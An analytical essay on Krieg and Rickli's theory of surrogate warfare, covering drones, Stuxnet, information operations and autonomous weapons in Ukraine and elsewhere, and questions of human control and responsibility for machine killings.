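# Andreas Krieg on technological surrogates: drones, cyber operations and autonomous weapons in war

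## What Krieg and Rickli mean by surrogate warfare

Surrogate warfare means fighting through a substitute that bears the burdens of war. Mercenaries, militias and allied states have served as surrogates for centuries. Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, and Jean-Marc Rickli, who heads work on global and emerging risks at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argue that armed drones, hostile computer code and autonomous weapons now do so too. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

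They developed the idea over several publications. Krieg (2016), in *Externalizing the burden of war*, used it to explain President Obama's policy in the Middle East. That December, he announced a joint book with Rickli in a short essay, *Surrogate War and the Illusion of State-Centrism* (2016). In a 2018 article in *Defence Studies*, the two conceded that handing off the burden of war was a pre-modern habit and said the novelty lay in the changed relation between the state and its soldiers. Their book, *Surrogate Warfare* (2019), has chapters on the history of the practice, on machines as bearers of the burden, and on relations between patron and surrogate. According to a review by Williams (2020), its sixth chapter applies just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how fighting is justified.

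### Patrons, surrogates and the burden of war

In Krieg and Rickli's terms, a surrogate is a person, group or machine that bears some or all of the burden of war on behalf of a patron, which is a state or group. This burden can be human, financial, operational or political. "Surrogate" comes from the Latin *surrogare*, to elect as a substitute, and Krieg takes the etymology literally, in that a surrogate stands in for the patron's own ground forces.

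Some surrogates supplement the patron's soldiers, adding a skill or extra numbers while those soldiers go on fighting. Ancient empires hired slingers from the Balearic Islands and archers from Crete for this purpose. Other surrogates substitute for the patron's soldiers. According to Krieg and Rickli, Venice, Florence and Genoa had handed almost all of their warfare to outsiders by the fourteenth century. A drone can do either job. It supplements special forces when it gives them air cover, but when it hunts a suspected militant in Yemen with no American soldier nearby, it substitutes for troops Washington would otherwise have had to send.

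The main motive for using a surrogate is to avoid the cost of sending troops. In his article on Obama, Krieg weighs this cost against urgency, meaning how immediate a leader believes a threat to vital interests is, together with any humanitarian reason to intervene. When the expected cost exceeds the urgency, a leader who still wants to shape the outcome uses a surrogate. Such a leader hopes to avoid losses like those in Afghanistan and Iraq. By the figures Krieg cites, those wars involved 2 million American service members, killed 6,000 Americans and wounded 40,000, and cost more than $1.5 trillion. A patron may also use a surrogate because it lacks the troops or skills for a job, or because it prefers to spend on equipment instead of people, as the US increasingly did in its defence budgets in those years.

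Deniability matters where open involvement would be illegal or unpopular. In Libya, Qatar gave rebels arms, money and training, possibly in breach of a UN Security Council resolution. The United States tacitly approved, but did not want to be seen doing the same. Surrogates can also have local legitimacy. Fighters from a country's own society can achieve things that foreign troops cannot, because the population will see the foreigners as invaders.

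Machines can serve most of these purposes. They keep soldiers out of danger and fill gaps in capability, and a computer worm such as Stuxnet, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, can conceal who sent it. But Krieg's own evidence suggests that machines can undermine local legitimacy, since American drone strikes in Yemen and Pakistan turned people against the United States and weakened local authorities.

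### War without the citizen-soldier

The motives for using surrogates are old, but Krieg and Rickli think the tie between armies and the societies behind them has changed. They start from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832. Rickli, writing alone in GCSP's *Surrogate warfare and the transformation of war in the 2020s* (2021), describes Clausewitz's trinity as a set of ties between society, state and soldier, with security as its purpose. (Clausewitz himself wrote of passion, chance and reason, and linked them mainly to the people, the army and the government. The Israeli historian Martin van Creveld coined the phrase "trinitarian war" in 1991.) In this model, the state sends citizen-soldiers to fight to make society as a whole safer. The people who benefit from a war also pay for it through taxes and bury its dead, so they have reason to watch the government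 that wages it.

In his December essay, Krieg uses four adjectives to describe the conflicts that loosen these ties. They are *globalised* because people, money and ideas cross borders so freely that a conflict anywhere may affect anyone, and no single authority can contain it. They are *privatised* because non-state groups compete with states for authority, and states in the developing world lost any monopoly on violence long ago. They are *securitised* because societies treat something as a security threat when it feels like one, whether or not there is an identifiable enemy. Krieg argues that subjective risk has replaced the visible enemy since the Cold War ended, and that doing nothing can look worse than overreacting. Finally, they are *mediatised* because cameras and networks turn war into a spectacle for audiences at home and abroad, and one recorded mistake can damage a government's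 legitimacy with all of them.

In these conditions, a leader faces a public that wants protection from a distant danger it cannot see, without losing many lives or spending much money. A surrogate can help the leader meet these demands by replacing the citizen-soldier. The state still acts and can present itself as society's protector, but in Williams's summary of the book's claim, many of the most serious burdens now fall outside the triangle. Krieg at first called this "non-trinitarian" war. He and Rickli later settled on "neo-trinitarian", and the softer prefix fits Rickli's concession in his GCSP essay that tension between the United States and China will probably keep the older kind of war alive.

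One link in this chain, public pressure to avoid casualties, is weaker than it looks. In his article on Obama, Krieg treats sensitivity to casualties mostly as something political elites believe about the public. He cites press reports of polls from 2014 and 2015, some of which found Americans ready to send ground troops against the jihadist group Islamic State. If that is right, leaders took the soldier out of the trinity without society insisting on it. In a Polytechnique Insights interview, *Is there anything new about 'surrogate' warfare?*, Krieg also argued that decision makers in Russia and China, as well as in the West, no longer want to launch major combat operations. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is hard to reconcile with that claim.

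### Surrogates and proxies

Proxy war usually means a war in which an outside power backs a local party that does the fighting. Krieg and Rickli want a wider term, and they open their book with cases that "proxy" fits poorly. At Kadesh, in the thirteenth century BC, a Hittite army surprised and encircled the Egyptian pharaoh Ramses II before two major parts of his army had arrived. Mercenaries from Canaan, the N'rn, helped him hold out until reinforcements came the next day. In 1579 the English privateer Francis Drake captured a Spanish treasure ship off the Pacific coast of South America, and he brought home spoils worth half the Crown's ordinary annual revenue. Drake, who sailed under Elizabeth I's licence, gave her a naval capability she otherwise lacked and some deniability while she sought reconciliation with Spain.

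In 1964, the political scientist Karl Deutsch defined proxy war as a conflict between two foreign powers, fought on the soil of a third country and disguised as a quarrel over that country's internal affairs. Rauta (2021), in *Framers, founders, and reformers*, identifies this definition as the starting point for most later work. Deutsch's definition doesn't cover Ramses, who fought the Hittites openly with the N'rn at his side, or Drake, who attacked Spain's own shipping, because neither was intervening in another country's civil war.

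Krieg also distinguishes surrogates from proxies. A proxy takes orders from its patron and replaces the patron's whole military effort, whereas a surrogate may replace only the infantry. Patron and surrogate need not have agreed to cooperate. In Krieg's account, when American aircraft bombed Islamic State in Iraq in 2014, the Iranian-backed militias fighting it on the ground became tacit surrogates of the United States.

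Vladimir Rauta, a political scientist at the University of Reading who has mapped the research on proxy war, gives reasons to doubt that the gap is so wide. Krieg treats proxy war as largely a relic of the Cold War. Rauta thinks this association is mistaken and has narrowed the whole field. Cardinal Richelieu, for example, fought the Habsburgs through proxies in the early 1630s, when money troubles delayed France's entry into the Thirty Years' War. The older research also looked beyond states. A 1984 study counted guerrillas and terrorist organisations among possible proxies, and scholars now accept that a non-state group can also be the sponsor. Rauta lists "surrogate warfare" among the new labels that he thinks proxy war researchers should discourage.

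Sparing the patron some of the harm of war does not distinguish surrogate warfare from proxy war either. In *The Return of Great Power Proxy Wars?*, Jenne and Siroky define proxy war as armed conflict fought by an actor's surrogate, typically at a distance that shields the actor from some of the human and reputational costs.

That leaves forces that fight beside their patron, as at Kadesh, and machines. Rickli emphasizes the machines, arguing in the GCSP essay that surrogate warfare differs from proxy war because "technology has become a surrogate in its own right". Much of the concept's claim to be new therefore depends on whether a machine can be a surrogate.

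### Whether a tool can be a surrogate

A militia commander can refuse an order, sell the weapons, ask for more money or change sides. Most of what researchers want to know about proxy war follows from this freedom. Rauta (2020), in *Proxy Warfare and the Future of Conflict*, describes such wars as strategic bargains in which each party's success depends on what the others choose to do. Syrian rebel factions tailored their messages to regional powers and ended up in a kind of bidding war for support. Yemen's Houthi rebels raised nearly $300,000 for Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that was nominally backing them. A drone can malfunction or miss, but it has no interests and cannot refuse, so an air force does not bargain with it. If militias and drones both count as surrogates, a theory of how surrogates behave would apply to only some of them, and one that applied to all of them might explain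 very little.

Rauta does not make this argument. In the 2021 survey, Rauta does not consider whether a machine could be a proxy. The definitions in the 2020 article exclude machines, but only by their wording, with one referring to a "politically motivated, local actor" and another to an "existing actor in the conflict". The article also quotes a passage on Libya that lists Emirati drones alongside Russian contractors and African recruits, but Rauta uses it to show how far outside powers had entered the war. The objection therefore draws on the scholarship about proxies, but it has not been tested in that scholarship.

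Krieg's own writing gives it some support. In the article on Obama, he defines surrogates as human or technological, then warns that they are "ultimately autonomous actors who always have an agenda of their own". No drone in 2016 fitted that description. His list of dangers also treats human surrogates and drones separately. Human surrogates can pursue their own goals and aid can end up with local strongmen, while drone strikes can endanger civilians and widen support for the enemy.

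Krieg and Rickli's best reply is that they classify surrogates by who bears the burden of war, so a surrogate doesn't need a will of its own. In their book, a surrogate is a substitute that bears this burden in a patron's name, and Rickli's later definition explicitly includes "a technological tool". A drone can therefore be a surrogate even though it is a tool. Grouping drones with militias also helps explain how a government that wants to act in a war without sending infantry can choose between them, which a theory limited to proxies would miss. Krieg writes that in American policy, high-tech platforms supplied the striking power where human surrogates were "either absent or deemed unreliable".

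The reply still leaves unclear what counts as a technological surrogate. Krieg includes crewed aircraft because they can strike from high altitude with little risk. But their pilots belong to the patron's own military, and by the same test howitzers, cruise missiles and many much older weapons would qualify, because they also put distance between soldiers and danger.

It is also unclear in what sense a machine bears a burden. A mercenary can die in place of a patron's soldier, but when a drone crashes, the patron pays for a new one. Using the machine removes some of the danger to the side that owns it and moves some to other people. Krieg accepts this. He borrows the sociologist Martin Shaw's phrase "risk-transfer" war for campaigns that shift the burden from the military to civilians, and he places drones squarely in that category. The people under the aircraft then carry part of the burden,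 although nobody would call them the patron's surrogates.

Cost can explain why a government prefers a drone to a battalion, but not why one surrogate then prolongs a war and another abandons it. Krieg expects artificial intelligence to change the relationship between patron and surrogate because it replaces human decisions, whereas earlier tools only assisted them. The Polytechnique Insights interview presents this as a break with every earlier kind of surrogacy. A machine that picks its own targets would have some of a militia commander's discretion, but it would have nothing to bargain for.

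## How drones, cyber operations and autonomous weapons take on the burden of war

### Remotely piloted drones

A remotely piloted drone spares infantry and also protects its own pilot, who is not on board. This also lowers the political risk, since the enemy has no airmen to capture and parade.

In the Polytechnique Insights interview, Krieg describes the use of drones, for efficiency and to keep men and women off the ground, as "an old trend". Howitzers and cruise missiles already kept attackers at a distance, so he partly concedes the objection that a drone is just another long-range weapon.

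Drones spare the patron some of its human losses, but it still needs skilled people and has to keep paying for large numbers of machines. *The War in Ukraine* (Rickli and Mantellassi, 2024), a GCSP study of the first two years of the full-scale invasion, cites estimates for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a video feed. Between 10 and 80 percent of their flights succeed, depending on the pilot's skill. The armies lose around 90 percent of the drones they use, typically after three to six flights, and Ukraine alone was losing up to 10,000 a month.

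Rickli's main example from before that invasion is the autumn 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian enclave inside Azerbaijan. In his GCSP essay, he reports that Armenia lost 47 percent of its combat vehicles and 93 percent of its artillery in six weeks, and he finds it striking that a small state could inflict such losses. But he gives no source for either figure and does not say how much of the loss drones caused. Artillery and ground troops destroyed some of the equipment, and retreating Armenian soldiers abandoned some. Rickli also uses the war to illustrate growing autonomy in weapons, although Azerbaijan's best-known drone, the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, has a pilot on the ground.

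Azerbaijan's losses were also higher than Armenia's equipment losses would suggest. Its infantry had to fight its way to the hill town of Shusha, whose capture in November led to a ceasefire within days. The defence ministry counted about 2,900 Azerbaijani soldiers dead, in a country of ten million. The drones spared Azerbaijani pilots and made the ground offensive easier, but did not replace it.

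### Cyber operations

Stuxnet comes much closer to replacing a military operation outright. In Krieg and Rickli's account, the worm entered Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz on a USB flash drive and infected the Windows-based systems that regulated the machinery. The Siemens-made control software then altered the rotor speeds of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Vibration and distortion destroyed the machines without the operators noticing. Once inside, the worm worked on its own, with nobody steering it from overseas. In late November 2009, cameras installed by the International Atomic Energy Agency showed workers carrying crates of broken centrifuges out of an underground laboratory. By late spring 2010, Iran had to replace more than 10 percent of its centrifuges.

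Krieg and Rickli share the common view that the United States and Israel built Stuxnet together. Bombing Natanz would have taken aircraft and crews, and might have started a war. The worm let the two governments damage one of Iran's best-protected sites without mobilising troops, and plausibly deny responsibility. It therefore spared them human, operational and political burdens. Its purpose was limited, however. Krieg and Rickli call the operation a success because Iran had to divert time and resources to repairs, which is a much less demanding standard than ending the nuclear programme.

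Some of the burden stayed with people. Someone had to carry the worm in on a USB drive, knowingly or not. Such attacks also take a long time to prepare. Rickli and Mantellassi report that Russia needed 19 months to plan its 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and two and a half years for the one in 2016. Attackers have to tailor the code to a particular target, so they can't easily redirect it when the situation changes.

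Stuxnet also affected outsiders, spreading well beyond Natanz. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected computers, about 60 percent of them in Iran. Most suffered little harm, because the destructive code activated only when it found the particular equipment it was built to attack. But the spread helped expose the operation. A Belarusian antivirus firm found the worm on a customer's computers in Iran, and researchers then published analyses of the code, which weakened the deniability that had made the operation attractive.

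The 2017 NotPetya attack did far more damage to bystanders. Rickli and Mantellassi attribute it to Sandworm, a Kremlin-backed hacking group. The attack targeted Ukraine but shut down computers around the world and caused more than $10 billion of damage, much of it to companies that had no part in the conflict.

Since 2022, cyberattacks have mattered less in Ukraine than many experts predicted. Rickli and Mantellassi count 636 reported attacks on Ukraine and 331 on Russia by December 2023. Most only blocked access to websites or leaked stolen data. They conclude that cyberattacks are not enough to make an enemy accept defeat when a state uses them alone and ad hoc. No government has yet used a computer worm in place of an army, though a worm may substitute for a bombing raid.

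The example of cyber surrogacy that most interests Rickli and Mantellassi is Ukraine's "IT Army", a crowd of volunteers. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called on hackers and hobbyists to join it in the first days of the invasion. Its Telegram channel gained up to 300,000 users, though far fewer probably took part. Organisers posted targets there, and volunteers defaced the energy company Gazprom's website and disrupted Russian rail and flight bookings. The state gained labour it did not have to recruit or house, while the volunteers took on a legal and physical risk. Rickli and Mantellassi ask whether someone who disrupts Russian military communications from a third country becomes a legitimate target there, but they leave the question open.

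### Information operations

Krieg thinks the real novelty is in information. A state introduces a story into another country's public debate, hoping to influence whole communities and break up the consensus that policy depends on. Citizens then pressure their own government. Krieg sees war as ultimately about changing an opponent's will, and he thinks this method can do that without the state itself fighting. It also stays below the threshold of war, and he calls it "almost undetectable and definitely not illegal". Besides Russia, he names the United Arab Emirates, which he thinks has changed French debate about Islam and the Arab world by influencing academics and journalists.

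Krieg calls the citizens who pass on such stories "coincidental surrogates". A conspiracy theory may start in Russia, but people in the targeted country spread it for their own reasons, not as Russian agents. The patron does not have to pay or protect them, and there are no orders for investigators to trace back to it. The harm falls on the targeted society, whose own members weaken trust in its institutions.

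The term stretches the definition of a surrogate a long way. Someone who shares a false story may not know that a patron exists, and often bears none of the burden of war. That person is also human, while the technology consists of the networks, automated accounts and ranking algorithms that spread the story further. Rickli's essay counts bots as surrogates alongside human trolls. Krieg is describing a mixture of people and software, in which it is hard to say who has taken over which tasks from whom.

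Rickli and Mantellassi are also more cautious about novelty, regarding information warfare as old and only its tools as new. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, identified a Russian network of at least 193 websites that promoted Moscow's view of the war. Yet Rickli and Mantellassi judge that Russian disinformation was less effective in the West early in this war than around the 2016 American election. It did better in countries such as India and South Africa, where many people already distrusted the West. That pattern fits Krieg's idea quite well, because stories spread through people willing to repeat them. It also suggests that such campaigns amplify opinions more than they create them, which would make them a weaker weapon than he implies.

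Ukraine's own information campaign, by contrast, helped win over Western publics, whose governments then sent weapons. Those weapons made more fighting possible, but Ukrainian soldiers still had to do it.

### Robots and autonomous weapons

A remotely piloted drone protects the pilot's body but still needs the pilot's judgement. Krieg argues that artificial intelligence can replace that judgement too, so that a commander could delegate the whole decision. "You're not supplementing the human brain," he says. "You're substituting it." He says this is already happening in military machines. Chinese researchers, he says, are working to take people out of the decision, and the United States, which once insisted on keeping them in, is moving the same way. A patron that delegated the decision would need fewer trained operators and depend less on radio links that an enemy can jam, but Krieg thinks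 it would also lose control of the surrogate.

In Ukraine, autonomous navigation replaced much of the drone pilot's skill, but people still decided what to attack. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. It found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 percent to 70 to 80 percent. One or two drones could do the work of eight or nine, and a soldier could learn to use the system in half an hour to a day. But AI-equipped drones were rare. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, when its forces began buying a batch of 10,000 with AI.

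In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of remotely operated ground robots and FPV drones, and sent no infantry. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, still describes AI in this war mainly as support for human operators, who keep control of lethal decisions. There may be exceptions. Rickli and Mantellassi cite reports that a Ukrainian drone called the Saker Scout attacked targets on its own when jamming cut off its operator. On the evidence up to early 2026, though, AI mostly supplements human judgement, and Krieg's stronger claim is a forecast.

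### Ukraine as a test of the argument

Krieg and Rickli developed their theory with distant, limited wars in mind, as Rickli and Mantellassi come close to admitting. They cite the 2019 book for the expectation that states would compete below the threshold of open war and increasingly use technological surrogates. They write that such analyses reflected a general expectation that war would become small and remote. Russia later sent 200,000 troops into Ukraine, contrary to that expectation.

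They find that ammunition, conventional weapons, logistics and the number and quality of personnel still matter most. At the peak of its offensive, Russia was firing more than 60,000 shells a day, while Ukraine fired at most about 7,000. Artillery caused over 70 percent of all casualties. Drones helped mainly by finding targets for the artillery, and they could not seize or hold ground. Many of Ukraine's early successes with drones depended on Russian mistakes, such as sending armoured columns forward without proper air defence.

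Part of this is now out of date. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that drones caused less than 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and more than 70 percent by 2025. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimates in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) that Ukraine will make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026. Russia plans to make more than 7 million. Katola (2026) reports in *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours* that Russia used more than 10,000 of these drones on one day in October. Ukraine's drone forces say they hit 20,002 Russian soldiers in November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026).

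In some tasks, machines now clearly substitute for people or for forces that Ukraine lacks. Ukraine had no working navy, but according to Kostiuk and colleagues, it has disabled or destroyed about a third of Russia's pre-war Black Sea Fleet with explosive drone boats, aerial drones and missiles. The boats gave Kyiv a naval capability, much as Drake did for Elizabeth I. On land, Farrell reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) that robots carried out 31,398 missions in October, up from 7,511 in January. Most were supply runs, and some brought back the wounded. Soldiers would otherwise have had to make many of these journeys.

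Casualty estimates also suggest that drones have eased Ukraine's burden. According to NV's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses at nearly 8-to-1, CSIS says* (2026), Russia suffered two to three casualties for each Ukrainian one during much of the war, but nearly eight in the first half of 2026. CSIS credits Ukraine's drones with a large part of the change. With Russian losses above 30,000 a month, that ratio implies around 4,000 Ukrainian casualties a month. CSIS's *Russia-Ukraine War in 10 Charts* estimates 500,000 to 600,000 Ukrainian casualties from February 2022 to December 2025, or roughly 11,000 to 13,000 a month. If both estimates are about right, Ukraine's monthly losses have fallen by around two-thirds.

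Even so, Ukraine still has a mass army, and its society has suffered enormous losses. In 24 Kanal's *Украина потеряла около 50 тысяч солдат на поле боя* (2026), President Zelensky puts the dead at about 50,000 and the wounded at about 400,000, with many others missing. Radio Svoboda's *Зеленський стверджує, що сили РФ втратили вбитими приблизно 700 тисяч осіб* cites a much higher BBC figure of 200,000 dead from February 2026. Even Zelensky's figure is about eight times the American death toll in Afghanistan and Iraq that, in Krieg's account, pushed Washington towards surrogates.

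Drones also create some of the danger that other machines protect people from. Ground robots became necessary because Russian FPV drones had made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. Drones can lift much of the burden of war from their owner when the other side has none, as with the United States over Yemen, but when both sides have millions, each side's machines add to the other's burden, and civilians bear some of it. Rannou (2026) reports in *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv* that more than 630 Russian drones flew over the capital between 1 August and 20 October, twice as many as in the same weeks of 2025.

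The machines also still need infantry. Firsov points out that Russia can take territory only with foot soldiers, although they now advance in groups of two to four instead of 30 to 50. Kostiuk and colleagues found only two or three ground robots for every 30 soldiers in a typical unit. Weather also affects drone operations. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*, reports that when Russian troops attacked under fog on 13 November, the number of soldiers that Ukraine's drone forces reported hitting fell to 437, from 688 the day before.

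The war has also drawn Ukrainian society closer to its army, the opposite of what one would expect from neo-trinitarian war. Civilians raised money online for early drones, and they modified commercial models to carry explosives. They still report Russian troop movements through a government app, and charities have helped to train hundreds of thousands of military personnel. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, puts this year's state allocation at around 30 billion euros for 9 million drones. Ukrainian commanders want machines to replace soldiers because Russia has many more people to send. Krieg and Rickli list a shortage of troops among the motives for using surrogates, so their theory covers this case, although Kyiv is not using drones to keep a distant war out of its citizens' lives.

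Russia fits the idea of shielding society better, though machines do not provide most of the shielding. Basmat (2026), in *Over 242,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation*, reports that journalists had confirmed at least 242,747 Russian dead by name up to late August. Nearly half were volunteers or recruited prisoners, and only about 20,000 were mobilised men. Russian commanders sent units of former convicts and Wagner mercenaries into suicidal charges just to draw fire and reveal Ukrainian positions, according to Rickli and Mantellassi, although drones could have done some of that work.

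## Who controls a machine surrogate, and who answers for it

A patron that delegates fighting to a surrogate also gives up some control. Krieg and Rickli, according to Williams, treat this as a trade-off in which states shield themselves from risk but have to let surrogates pursue some of their own priorities.

How much control a patron gives up depends largely on how close it stays. Special forces who live alongside a militia can see how it uses its weapons. A patron that trains fighters at a distant base and sends them home sees much less, and one that only provides money sees even less. The most distant patron merely benefits from fighting that a group would have done anyway.

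Distance matters because human surrogates have their own aims. In September 2015, Syrian fighters whom the United States had trained to fight Islamic State gave six pickup trucks and some of their ammunition to an intermediary of the Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, in return for safe passage.

A drone doesn't need safe passage, but a patron can lose control of it in other ways. Software trained on example images to recognise objects can misread scenes unlike those examples, and its makers often can't predict which ones. Every drone running the same software has the same fault. Speed makes supervision harder, because a person who needs several seconds to understand a screen can't stop an attack that takes one second. A drone that flies without a radio link to avoid jamming can't receive an order to turn back.

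The trade-off holds for machines too, but a patron has to manage it differently. Once fighting has started, a patron can still pay a militia more, threaten it or send it advisers. With an autonomous weapon, the patron has to exercise most of its control before launch, by testing the weapon and limiting where, when and what it may attack.

### Degrees of human involvement

Military writers often classify weapons by what a person does during an attack. With a human "in the loop", someone approves each attack, as the pilot of an FPV drone does. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets itself while someone watches and can stop it. Some ships' guns can work this way against incoming missiles. With a human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes once the weapon is active. Such weapons existed before modern AI; Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles an area until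 it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it.

A person in the loop may not understand the attack. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers operating it had about a minute to decide whether that classification was right.

Human approval can be just as cursory when software proposes the targets. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, writes that Israel's Lavender system reportedly produced a database of some 37,000 potential human targets in Gaza, and that the American system Maven has helped generate more than 1,000 targets a day. He considers this use of AI more controversial, and deadlier for civilians, than autonomous weapons have been so far. On 28 February 2026, an American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed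 more than 156 people, most of them children. A US inquiry found that targeting data still listed the school as part of a neighbouring military compound, years after the two had separated. Officials blamed the old data rather than the technology, but faster targeting leaves less time to notice that a record is out of date.

Cases like these explain why campaigners and diplomats ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 popularised in 2013 and that still has no agreed definition. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people behind it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it. By this standard, a commander who sent a well-understood weapon against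 a radar station in an empty desert might have meaningful control without touching the controls, while someone rushed into pressing a button might lack it. The UN talks on autonomous weapons have used another phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", in which "context-appropriate" leaves governments plenty of room to disagree. The phrase appears in the title of a chair's paper among Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

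Krieg's most alarming claims concern weapons with nobody in or on the loop. In the Polytechnique Insights interview, he says that a patron always has a degree of control over a surrogate, but that with AI "the human is no longer able to control it". For a weapon like the Harpy, this is true only after launch, because a person has already chosen the place, the time and the kind of target. The claim is more convincing as a point about supervision, since people cannot supervise machines that act faster than they can follow. The book is apparently more cautious. According to Williams's summary, it says that networks of technological surrogates may in future operate at speeds that make meaningful human control increasingly redundant.

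As early as 2012, American policy was also looser than the firm rule about human involvement that Krieg recalls. A Pentagon directive that year called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and allowed autonomous weapons that passed a senior review.

Krieg also asks whether people will eventually need machines to control the machines. Simple versions already exist, such as software that blocks an attack outside a set area, or a timer that disarms a weapon. A person writes the rule and the software applies it, so the patron keeps control. Krieg calls the prospect a slippery slope, and the problem would get worse if the supervising software, like the weapon, learned from examples. Someone would then have to check that software, which might well have the same blind spots as the weapon.

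### What a patron can settle in advance

A machine can't desert or bargain, so in some respects it is the easiest surrogate for a patron to control. The patron can also set its limits beforehand. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restrict the others to certain kinds of target, areas and periods. A patron can build such limits into a machine, as Stuxnet's makers did, but can only demand them of a militia.

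A machine can also leave better evidence than a human surrogate. A drone's computer can store the camera footage and how the software classified it, whereas a militia commander can lie about what he saw and what he thought it was. The record only helps if the computer survives and someone outside the patron's army gets to read it.

A machine's obedience is also a drawback, because soldiers and militiamen sometimes refuse to fire on civilians, while a machine would carry out a patron's order for a massacre. Limits on a machine also cover only what somebody anticipated, so a commander who confines a drone to one street for ten minutes may still not know who will walk down it.

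Even so, Krieg seems too pessimistic about control in general. A well-tested weapon that attacks one kind of military target, in a small area and for a short time, may be easier to control than any militia. The patron has less control as the area, the time and the variety of targets increase.

### The responsibility gap

In 2019, the states in the UN talks agreed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". That principle doesn't settle who should answer for it when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that there might be nobody to hold responsible. Others call this the "responsibility gap", a phrase Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for learning machines in general.

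Sparrow argues against blaming the designers. If they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk by using it. And the more autonomous a machine is, the less its makers can predict or determine what it does. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Commanders already answer for shells that miss, but an autonomous weapon may hit exactly the target it selected, and Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair to blame a commander for a target that no order determined. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. He believes a war can be just only if someone can answer for the people it kills, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

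If the weapon has an operator, that person may get the blame by default. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Somebody who watches dozens of drones and has a few seconds to veto an attack may have to answer for a death they had no real chance to prevent.

Sparrow had in mind machines so sophisticated that their choices are in some sense their own. Michael Robillard replied in 2018 that no such machines are in question, and that a weapon's apparent decision is the result of decisions by the people who designed and deployed it. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared weapons with bridges in 2016. Engineers build a bridge to an agreed standard of reliability, and they are to blame if it collapses because they fell short of that standard. If it collapses even though everyone worked carefully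 to a reasonable standard, the deaths are accidental and nobody is to blame.

These replies answer Sparrow's philosophical claim fairly well, at least for the weapons that exist now. The legal problem is harder to dismiss, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If a developer skimps on testing, an operator misreads the manual and a commander picks a crowded district, civilians may die without any of the three having committed a crime. Command responsibility, the doctrine under which commanders are liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, doesn't help much, since a machine can't commit a crime.

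In principle, the state is the easiest party to hold to account, because it answers for what its armed forces do and nobody has to prove that a particular soldier meant harm. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should pay for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons even when no individual was at fault. But it is difficult to make states pay. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Eight years later, the United States agreed to compensate the victims' families, without admitting legal liability.

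### Engineers and Project Maven

Williams, who otherwise admires much of the book, complains that Krieg and Rickli leave software engineers out of this chain. He says they discuss how far the chain of command can preserve responsibility, but don't consider whether to bring engineers within the law of armed conflict or whether a change of culture in technology firms could act as "soft" regulation. He finds the omission surprising because the book attributes Google's withdrawal from Project Maven largely to unease among the company's staff.

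The Pentagon started Maven in 2017, at first to pick out objects in drone footage. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in it, some resigned, and in 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The employees had no legal power to force this, so the episode supports Williams's point about culture. But other contractors continued the work, and the programme grew into the targeting system that American forces use today. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

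Legal liability would apply to every firm, whatever its culture, but an engineer may not know how an army will use a piece of code. Developers also usually finish their work before a war begins, while a war crime has to be connected to an armed conflict, as the lawyers Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack pointed out in 2014. Williams is right that the book should have discussed engineers, especially since so much military AI comes from private companies. But making engineers answer for civilian deaths would take more than extending existing law to them.

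### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without transmitting any radio signals. One dived towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. An early RBC-Ukraine report, *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені*, counted two dead and nine injured. On 24 August, the *New York Times* reported that the drone had been choosing its own target.

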